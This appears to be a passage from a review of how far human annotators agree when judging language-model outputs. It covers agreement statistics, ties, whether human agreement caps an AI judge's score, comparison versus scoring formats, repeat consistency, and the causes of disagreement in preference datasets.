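| Son and colleagues | 2024 | Five authors and ten hired experts, two per response | Scores from 1 to 5 | Identical scores | 52.2% |
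| Li, Alshomary and Muresan | 2024 | Three contractors | 104 rankings of three explanations, no ties | Kendall's tau | 0.42 for one pair of people, 0.167 for all three |
| Xie and colleagues | 2023 | 15 university volunteers, three per story | Scores from 1 to 5 | Correlation with the mean of the other two | 0.32–0.73 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2023 | Crowdworkers, three per story | Scores from 1 to 5, other stories | Correlation with the mean of the other two | 0.46–0.81 |
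| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Three annotators per comparison | Helpfulness, seven-point scale | AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Three annotators per response | Safety, five-point scale | AC1 or AC2 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Researchers against crowdworkers | Pairs of responses | Percentage agreement | About 63% |

The table doesn't show that Meta's safety annotators were excellent and the three contractors were poor, despite the differences in its last column.

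### How far apart the responses are

Meta's agreement figures for helpfulness vary with the models compared, even though the task and scale are the same. Agreement, measured by AC2, was near the bottom of its range when two models won about equally often, as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT did, and near the top when one model was clearly better. An in-house group could therefore raise its agreement by adding a much weaker model to the comparison.

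Agreement also tends to be higher when annotators can check the answer against something. Lyu and colleagues found that an annotator matched the most common choice of the other three on 74% of pairs about numerical data, but only 60% of pairs answering open questions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect users' ratings of language models, three annotators agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target.

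The Korean annotators agreed most often about the worst responses and least often about the best. Bai and colleagues similarly found that their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both responses were good. They suggest that better responses may be harder to tell apart, though good pairs were also rarer in the training data and closer in score. Either way, agreement figures from 2022 or 2023 are a poor guide to how often a group will agree about the much better responses of current models.

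### When nearly every answer is the same

*A Tale of Two Graphs* reports an AC1 of 0.95, which is the highest figure in the table and probably the least informative. Five annotators each reviewed the AI judge's 254 scores and found them "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 judgements. All five accepted 225 of the scores. The other 29 received 32 objections in total, so for at least 26 of them, only one of the five annotators objected.

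Krippendorff's alpha for these counts is between 0.02 and 0.07. The annotators agreed that the AI judge was usually right, but they rarely agreed on where it was wrong. They also saw the judge's reasoning before answering, which may have made them more likely to accept its score.

In Meta's safety evaluation, average agreement between annotators, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.92 on responses from the Llama 2 chat models. Agreement was lower for models such as Vicuna that gave unsafe responses more often, so the 0.92 partly reflects how rarely Llama 2 gave them.

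AC1 can still be a reasonable choice for lopsided data, where kappa also has problems. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) used AC1 because the ratings, which four senior members of the research team gave to profiles of scientists, were heavily skewed. But readers also need to see how often annotators gave each answer, because the coefficient alone doesn't show whether the annotators could pick out the exceptions.

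### Who and what stays in the data

Anthropic's 63% agreement is lower than OpenAI's figures, and Bai and colleagues called it poor. But Anthropic chose crowdworkers for having sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, not for agreeing with its researchers. It picked them from the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It also largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, whereas OpenAI wrote detailed instructions.

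Anthropic's approach may have brought in more varied judgements, which was part of the aim, but it also let errors through. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Selection may also explain why in-house volunteers agreed with each other less than crowdworkers did in the story study. Xie and colleagues measured agreement on five qualities for three kinds of story. The volunteers, 14 doctoral students and one member of staff, had lower correlations than the crowdworkers in 14 of the 15 cases and the same in the other. However, the crowdworkers had first passed a test that required them to score a human story highly and a nearly meaningless one poorly. Only ten of 100 passed. The two groups also read different stories, so the comparison can't show that in-house annotators are less consistent in general.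 Both groups rated GPT-3 as the best of the models.

Projects can choose which items to keep as well as which annotators. Son and colleagues gave their annotators a half-hour training session, a scoring guide and a model answer for every prompt. Two annotators still gave identical scores only 52.2% of the time. They were one point apart in 30.7% of cases and at least two points apart in 17.1%. The researchers averaged the scores that were one point apart and discarded the items with larger gaps.

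Removing the responses that divided annotators most raised agreement, although no annotator had changed their mind. About 63% of the remaining responses had identical scores. An AI judge tested on this data also has an easier task than it would in practice, because the most divisive responses are missing. Discussing items beforehand can raise agreement further, as it did among OpenAI's researchers.

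### Ties and the choice of measure

Suppose two annotators see no difference between the responses in the same 20% of pairs, and agree on the winner in 80% of the rest. If they can mark ties, they agree on 84% of all pairs. If they must choose a winner, they agree by chance on half of the pairs they can't tell apart, and overall agreement falls to 74%. If the developer discards those pairs, agreement is 80%.

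Projects differ in how they handle ties. The contractors who ranked explanations could not use them. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Lyu and colleagues allowed ties, but their annotators used them only 4.9% of the time, far less often than the colleagues in the diffusion study did. Clearer instructions on when to call a tie might have removed much of the disagreement in the diffusion study.

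The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. When rating the fluency of short stories, all three university volunteers gave the same score 39% of the time, compared with 17% for the crowdworkers. But the volunteers' scores were less correlated, at 0.42 against 0.64. The volunteers gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, so their scores often matched even though they agreed less about which stories were more fluent.

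Measures also differ in whether they count one annotator being stricter than another as disagreement. If one annotator scores four responses 5, 4, 3 and 2 and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ICC is 1 in the version that ignores strictness and 0.77 in the version that counts it. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* used the first version. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) used the second, for five experts' ratings of financial analyses, and found that scores varied more between experts than between analyses.

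The lowest figure in the table comes from complete rankings. The two contractors who agreed best had a tau of 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the same order. Li, Alshomary and Muresan don't explain how they calculated 0.167 for all three. If it is the average over the three pairs of people, the other two pairs had an average tau of only about 0.04, which is barely better than chance.

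The combined rankings still favored the two GPT-4 explanations fairly clearly. Over all 312 rankings, the human expert's explanation had a mean rank of about 2.4, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the GPT-4 versions. The contractors often disagreed about a particular set of explanations, but they ranked the human expert's last 59% of the time. Their rankings were therefore more useful for comparing the three methods than for choosing the best explanation in a given conversation.

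### Does human agreement cap a model's score?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score an AI judge can reach. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* concludes that disagreement among its five annotators sets this ceiling. Its best AI judge had a weighted kappa of 0.32 with the annotators, who averaged 0.34 when each was scored against the other four. But one annotator scored 0.41, so a higher score was possible.

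A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The highest agreement a model can reach is the share of people who choose the most popular option. This is never lower than the rate at which two people agree, and the two are equal only when all the options that anyone chooses are equally popular.

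The gap widens if the reference is a majority vote. With the same 70–30 split, the model that always picks A matches the majority of three people about 78% of the time, while a fourth person matches it about 61% of the time because they sometimes prefer B.

For scores, the cap follows from the same assumptions as the Spearman-Brown formula. If two annotators' scores correlate at r, a model that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate at √r with either of them. With r = 0.5, that is 0.71. Its correlation with the average of three annotators would be the square root of that average's reliability, √0.75 = 0.87.

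Some evidence suggests that models exceed human agreement. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, each annotator matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0% of the time. An AI judge that had seen a human-written answer scored 67.9% on the same measure, and a combination of methods scored 69.4%. The 69.4% is inflated, because the researchers chose the best method for each type of task using the same judgements they then scored it on. The 67.9% is a narrow lead, and it comes from the best of several methods. Neither result shows that the AI judge was much better than a person at predicting the group's choice, but both are hard to reconcile with a strict cap at 67%.

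Bai and colleagues found a similar result on about 320 comparisons. Their largest reward model, trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers themselves did, as one would expect if the model had learned what the crowdworkers had in common and lost some of their quirks. But Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, because the model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

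Many reports make AI judges look better than people by comparing annotators with each other but the AI judge with the annotators' combined score, which is less noisy and so easier to match. In *Clarify User Expertise*, agreement averaged 0.72 between people and 0.79 between the AI judge and the people's combined score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* made the same kind of comparison, using the annotators' consensus. Suppose three annotators' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and an AI judge's scores have the same correlation with each of theirs. The judge is then no better than a fourth annotator, but its correlation with their average is 0.61. A fair test compares each person and the AI judge with the same reference, which excludes that person's scores.

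A fair test can still miss a bias towards particular models. The AI judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a real difference of that size could change the order of two closely matched models.

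A model that beats the human agreement rate has predicted the annotators' shared view well, but that view may be wrong. If most annotators ranked response A first because they didn't check the court case it cites, an AI judge that also didn't check it would score higher on agreement than an annotator who checked it and ranked A lower.

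## Experiments on the question asked, and on asking twice

The way the developer asks for a verdict may affect whether annotators notice the invented court case in response A. Reading A next to a response that cites a different case gives them a reason to look up both, which they wouldn't have if they scored A alone. Researchers have studied such effects by showing annotators the same responses in different formats. A few have also asked the same person the same question twice, which shows how much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

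### Scoring separately or comparing side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same machine translations in three formats. In the separate format, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error and its severity, and a formula turned these marks into a score. In the side-by-side format, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations at once. In the simplified ranking, they only said whether one of two translations was better, much better, or about the same as the other. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

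| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error marking | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% and 7% | Baseline |
| Side-by-side error marking | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% | About 20% more |
| Simplified ranking | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% | About 60% less |

Song and colleagues conclude that comparison improves agreement, but the only sizeable gain is the 0.36 for side-by-side error marking in German, and the simplified ranking did almost no better than separate marking. The translators also made the separate judgements in 2023 and the others in 2024, so they had more experience by the time they compared translations side by side. All the figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

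The study gives a convincing reason why seeing two translations together might help. When both contained the same error, a translator marking them separately often caught it in one and missed it in the other, which made two equally flawed translations look different. For Chinese, translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. For German, the figures were 45% and 79%. This inconsistency also explains why separate marking produced the fewest ties.

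The choice of format hardly affected which system won. The same system won under all three formats in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the simplified ranking gave a different result, but that result was not statistically significant. On individual passages, however, two formats gave the same result only 55% to 64% of the time.

The strongest argument for simple ranking is therefore its speed. About seven people could make simple choices in the total time three people need to mark errors separately. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two annotators, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average a reliability of about 0.46 for the three and 0.69 for the seven. An in-house group that can't recruit four more people could use the time saved to cover more prompts.

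### The same people, scoring and choosing

What counts as an error is fairly clear in translation, but not in most chatbot responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the formats on 720 items from the dialogues that Anthropic published in 2022, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item had two responses. In one round, 33 computer science students scored every response from 1 to 5. In another, they chose between the two responses or said they had no preference, and noted how much better their choice was. The same two students judged each item in both formats. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague to leave room for personal interpretation.

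Neither scoring responses nor choosing between them produced clearly better agreement. On the numerical answers, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. When the researchers converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scored response as the winner, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for direct choices. This is evidence against the common belief that people agree more easily on comparisons than on scores.

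More surprisingly, switching between scores and choices changed the verdict nearly as often as switching students did. The same student's verdicts in the two formats matched on 60% of items and favored opposite winners on 12%. Two different students using the choice format gave the same verdict on 59%. By kappa, students agreed with themselves across formats somewhat better than with each other, at 0.50 against 0.40.

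Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers differed by at least 3 points, and only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were ambiguous in both. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because nobody repeated a round in the same format. If the students' answers varied from day to day anyway, the ambiguous items would also have changed between two identical rounds.

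An older and more dramatic result has a similar weakness. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that time. One group of 13 rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between the two responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and choices gave the same result in only 40.6% of cases. With this mix of answers, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about 33% of the time, so kappa is about 0.11.

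In most of these mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of cases). The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of cases, and those pairs tended to be closer in quality. Since different people used each format, the mismatches include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of the question.

Bansal and colleagues also found that which system seemed to have improved more could depend on whether people rated responses or chose between them. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. They then measured how often people preferred the picked response to one from a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it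 by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who finds a difference of a few points between two systems should therefore check whether the result holds in both formats.

### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing two responses works best when the differences are small but visible, such as an error in only one of two translations. But choosing between two responses, like ranking them, can't show that both are unacceptable.

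In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 160 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. The original crowdworkers had to pick one response from each pair. The new annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and had to explain their answers. For many pairs in the harmlessness half of the data, the majority answered "both are bad". In some of these pairs, both responses gave usable advice on something harmful, such as killing birds or cheating in an exam.

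A tie option wouldn't identify such pairs. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option. In a ranking of four or more responses, annotators could instead draw a line below the last response they would accept. If all three colleagues drew the line above D, the developer would know that D is both last and unusable.

Comparing two responses also doubles the reading, and annotators don't always finish it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people recruited online judged 1,000 pairs of responses on a screen where the text was blurred except around the mouse pointer. Recordings of the pointer show that annotators were more likely to skip the later parts of responses. If the court case appears in the last paragraph of response A, some annotators may never have seen it.

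The annotators reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they eventually chose. Agreement was higher when they reread a response, but lower when they took a long time or moved back and forth many times. De Langis and colleagues interpret the long reading paths as a sign of uncertainty. These are correlations, so they don't show that telling people to reread would make them agree more. Recorded reading times could still help organisers find pairs worth another opinion.

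### Confident wording and shared mistakes

Annotators can read a whole response and still miss its errors if it sounds convincing. The best-known experiment on this is *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers gave several models a hidden instruction with each prompt. The instruction was to answer with authority, as if the model knew the subject very well, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use very simple language. Crowdworkers saw only the responses. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was.

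The hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had marked, with the largest gap in assertive responses. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found the opposite, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

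Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that confident wording caused the higher scores. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing and were not an independent panel.

The crowdworkers were paying attention. In an earlier part of the study, they scored a response written for a different prompt below the genuine one more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on the kinds of error, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. But they also marked more factual errors in the responses written for other prompts, even though these were no less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of a response influences their answers to specific questions.

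Annotators can therefore agree closely because the same thing misleads them all. Suppose a fifth of the responses contain a false statement, worded so confidently that each annotator notices only one in five of them. If annotators never raise a false alarm and notice errors independently, two of them will agree on 94% of responses even though each misses 80% of the errors. Their AC1 will be 0.93, but their kappa only 0.17.

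In this example, a majority vote catches only about 10% of errors, half as many as one annotator working alone, because two of the three annotators must notice the same error for it to count. If the organisers instead check every response that any annotator has flagged, they catch 49%. For factual errors, one annotator's objection is a reason to look at the evidence, whatever the other two think.

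These experiments used 2023 models and crowdworkers, and colleagues who know a subject well may be harder to fool. A smaller test from November 2026 suggests that appearance can still influence an overall judgement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight annotators rate how similar pairs of responses were. The researchers had edited three of the pairs so that responses with different content shared the same headings, bullet points and other visible features. Annotators rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary low-similarity pairs, but slightly more similar overall on average. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

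### Asking the same person again

Most format experiments don't measure repeat consistency because it means paying for the same judgement twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of it. Participants chose between two answers to questions they had really asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

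| First answer | Chose the same side again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People who answered at random would have chosen the same side about 41% of the time, given how often participants in the study called a tie. The 68% is therefore well above chance, but it is low for people judging answers to their own questions, who should know what they want. The changes included moves from a preference to "about the same" as well as reversals.

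With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, even if the comparisons were independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The gap is in the expected direction, though, and the researchers took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better.

Qiu and colleagues found much steadier answers in their similarity study. Each of the eight annotators saw three pairs twice in every round, with the two responses in reverse order the second time. On a five-point scale, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point. As an attention check, the annotators also rated pairs of identical responses, and gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases.

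This doesn't mean that Qiu's annotators were themselves more reliable, because they judged similarity rather than preference and saw each repeat during the same round, at least 12 items after the original. Some may have remembered their first answer. Repeating items after a few days better indicates whether another round would produce the same ranking.

The annotators in this study were much less consistent with each other than with themselves. For similarity of meaning, where they repeated their own ratings most exactly, alpha between annotators was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for form. Annotators seem to have had fairly steady ideas about whether two responses meant the same thing, but their ideas differed, so consistency on repeated ratings doesn't show that annotators share a standard.

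### How inconsistency limits agreement

Two people can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. For choices between two responses, this follows from a short calculation. Suppose one annotator prefers A with probability a each time, and another does so with probability b. If every judgement is independent, then

- the first annotator repeats a choice with probability a² + (1 − a)²;
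- the second repeats a choice with probability b² + (1 − b)²;
- the two agree with each other with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The average of the two annotators' repeat rates minus their agreement rate is (a − b)², which is never negative and is zero only when both annotators have the same probability of choosing A. The same relationship holds when the three rates are averaged over many pairs of responses.

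Suppose two colleagues each repeat their own choice on 68% of pairs and agree with each other on 63%. They disagree on 37% of pairs, but they would still disagree on 32% if they had exactly the same tastes, so differences between them account for only 5 percentage points. A developer who saw only the 63% might conclude that the colleagues wanted different things and start writing longer instructions, when the main problem was that neither had a firm view of most pairs.

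If the colleagues instead repeated their own choices on 95% of pairs and still agreed with each other on 63%, nearly all the disagreement would come from stable differences between them. Clearer criteria might then help, or the developer might have to decide whose preference to follow.

A similar limit applies to scores. If each annotator's scores from two occasions correlate at 0.7, and the two annotators' underlying views correlate at 0.9, their actual scores will correlate at only about 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Charles Spearman worked out the general relationship in 1904, and researchers can use it in reverse to estimate how closely two people's underlying views match.

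Both calculations assume that annotators judge the repeated items under the same instructions and don't remember their earlier answers. If they do remember, their repeat rates will be too high and too much of the disagreement will look like a difference in taste. An in-house group can repeat a random tenth of its items a few days later with little extra work, and the results make it easier to decide whether to recruit more people. A second opinion from the same person reduces only that person's inconsistency, while an opinion from someone new also helps to average out differences in taste.

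### When an answer expresses no preference

Averaging can deal with inconsistency if each answer at least partly reflects what the person prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many answers may not. They draw on research into opinion polls, especially Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People will answer a question to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant, even if they have never formed a view.

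The paper divides annotators' answers into four types.

| Type | Origin of the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or didn't read carefully | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
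| Genuine preference | The person has a real taste or value, perhaps a weak one | Use it, and preserve differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell the types apart. Researchers can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the items, or check whether a person takes the same position on related items. Someone whose score for a simple greeting varies widely probably has no preference about it. Someone whose score changes with the wording has probably constructed a preference from the words that stood out.

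These tests can't detect when annotators interpret the question differently from one another, as long as each is consistent. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means emotionally supportive, both can pass every test. To detect the difference, researchers would have to ask them what they meant, or look for patterns in their answers across many items.

The researchers applied their ideas to two existing datasets in which people scored items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where someone had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as measurement artifacts, and considered one case a genuine but unsettled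 preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of answers in the whole dataset that lack a preference.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. When the same person scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

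When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent annotators moved the verdicts towards "harmful". The change would have been much smaller if the inconsistent answers had been random noise around the same average.

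The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep people who rate almost everything as harmful. This could produce at least part of the 13-point difference, even if those people had thought less carefully about each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

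Inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks, so inattention alone does not explain them. The annotators' backgrounds and personalities also hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Both findings make it harder for developers to avoid the problem by choosing better annotators.

Supporters of the usual approach have a better reply: a changeable choice can still express a weak preference. Suppose someone would choose A over B 75% of the time, depending on their mood and what they happened to notice. They would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), less often than the participants in the memory study did. But a majority vote of three such people would favour A 84% of the time, compared with 50% for three people with no preference. Averaging over many prompts would recover this difference.

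Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable, but they still worry that a single answer looks the same whether it comes from a weak preference, no preference, or a reaction to something irrelevant, such as which response appeared first. Collecting more answers cancels out the effects of having no preference, and shuffling the order does the same for position. The effects of wording are harder to cancel out because everyone in a round usually reads the same instructions.

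In a small in-house round, the argument matters most for prompts where the choice of reply doesn't matter. If three colleagues have to rank four polite replies to "Hello", they will produce three complete rankings, and the averages will look as precise as those for legal questions. Allowing ties or a "no preference" answer lets the colleagues avoid reporting preferences they don't have.

### Why annotators disagree

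Repeating a question shows whether a disagreement is stable, but not what caused it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, groups the causes into those that come from the data, the task and the annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed classification for responses from language models. It uses two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, people disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, the figure was 24%.

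Three of the researchers then classified 50 of the disagreements from each dataset by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
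| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. For example, annotators as a group often favour longer responses, but they differ over how long is too long, and an average hides this difference.

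The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples and collected no new judgements, so they could not check whether the annotators would have given the same answers again. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so these differences can seem to explain a choice even when the annotator picked more or less at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

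Yeh and colleagues had better information for their classification, because their three annotators had explained their answers. They identified six sources of unreliability in Anthropic's data:

- the original annotator made a clear mistake;
- the prompt asked for something that depends on personal taste;
- annotators cared about different qualities;
- annotators cared about the same qualities but set different thresholds for them;
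- both responses gave harmful suggestions;
- both responses were irrelevant or contained false information.

The main source of disagreement depended on which cases they examined. They had first compared Anthropic's labels with the scores of eight reward models. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, 64% of cases were clear mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred the response that suggested board games again. But where the three new annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% of cases involved such mistakes. Different thresholds accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29% and matters of taste for 28%.

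These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many doubtful labels, so they don't describe the whole dataset. They do suggest that disagreements within an attentive group are mostly about what counts as good, while obvious mistakes are easier to find where only one person judged each item.

Different kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. Rewriting an ambiguous prompt may remove a disagreement about what the user wanted, and a rule about length may settle one about detail. Neither will help with a disagreement over a poem. An in-house group has an advantage over a crowd platform because the organisers can ask a colleague to explain a surprising ranking. If annotator 3 says that A came last because the court case doesn't exist, the organisers can look up the case.

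## Whether other groups, and people of other backgrounds, agree

Annotators can look up the court case to check whether it exists, but they still have to judge how much a false citation should lower a response's rank. The three colleagues might agree that such a response always goes last, while three people at another company agree that a clear explanation matters more. Each group would then rank consistently, but the two groups' rankings would conflict.

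### Six pairs of researchers write their own rules

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, ran an experiment on this problem. Twelve of the paper's authors worked in six pairs, each representing a separate research group. All six pairs scored replies from the same set, rating each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The replies came from people and from early chatbots such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot. Every pair started with the same one-sentence definition of each criterion and had to work out the details.

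The partners first scored 50 replies separately, then discussed their differences for half an hour on a recorded video call. Pairs 1 and 2 rescored the same 50 in a new order, and repeated this until their kappa, averaged over the three criteria, passed 0.7. They could start a new batch only after that. Pairs 3 to 6 took a new batch after every discussion, whatever their kappa. Finally, each person scored 400 more replies, and each pair wrote guidelines for crowdworkers.

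Of the six pairs, only pairs 1 and 2 reached an agreement of 0.7. Their agreement dropped at the start of the second batch because new replies raised questions they hadn't discussed. In both batches, partners agreed with each other more than with the members of the other pair on all three criteria. The two pairs agreed most on appropriateness, which everyone took to mean that a reply made sense and fitted the conversation.

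The pairs had much less in common on the other two criteria, information content and humanlikeness. For information content, pair 1 scored how specific a reply was, while pair 2 looked at its length and whether its statements were valid. Pairs 3 and 6 judged how much new information the reply itself contained, so a short, generic reply scored low. Pairs 4 and 5 read the reply together with the prompt, and gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply that added nothing new. For humanlikeness, pairs 3 and 6 ignored the prompt and could give a high score to a reply that merely repeated it, while pairs 4 and 5 marked such a reply down.

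In one batch, the individual scores that a member of pair 5 gave for information content barely agreed with those of the four members of pairs 3 and 6 (kappas of 0.01 to 0.09), but agreed better with those of a member of pair 4 (kappa of 0.39).

### Crowdworkers with different guidelines

Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to different crowdworkers, who scored the same 400 replies. The workers first had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. Ten people attempted the trial for each of the first two guidelines, and only three passed for the first and four for the second.

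| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using pair 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using pair 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using pair 1's, one using pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Both using pair 3's | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Both using pair 4's | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Both using pair 5's | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Both using pair 6's | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
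| Different guidelines from pairs 3 to 6 (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On average, workers with the same guidelines agreed more than workers with different ones, but there were exceptions. For appropriateness, agreement between workers using pair 5's guidelines and those using pair 6's was 0.57, higher than the agreement within either group. Agreement within groups was also low, even though all these workers had passed the trial.

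Pair 4's guidelines produced by far the highest agreement on information content and humanlikeness, perhaps because they made the three criteria almost the same. They tied appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness to whether a reply made sense and related to the conversation. Under these guidelines, GPT-3 averaged 4.54 for appropriateness, 4.31 for information content and 4.53 for humanlikeness, and each other chatbot's three averages were similarly close together.

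A developer would care most about whether different guidelines rank the chatbots in the same order. For information content, GPT-3 ranked first of ten (including the human replies) under pair 4's guidelines and ninth under pair 6's. Spearman's rho between these two orders, calculated from the published averages, is −0.01, so neither order helps predict the other. Pairs 3 and 6, who had similar rules, had a rho of 0.83, and pairs 4 and 5 had 0.89. For appropriateness, though, pairs 4 and 6 had a rho of 0.94.

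Six pairs is a small sample, and all twelve researchers were co-authors rather than professional annotators. The researchers deliberately kept the starting definitions vague and asked each pair to write guidelines that would make other people score alike, which encourages any rule that is easy to follow. Real groups that start from a detailed standard should diverge less. Both the people and the guidelines differed between pairs, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but pairs with similar rules agreed closely, which suggests that the rules mattered a great deal.

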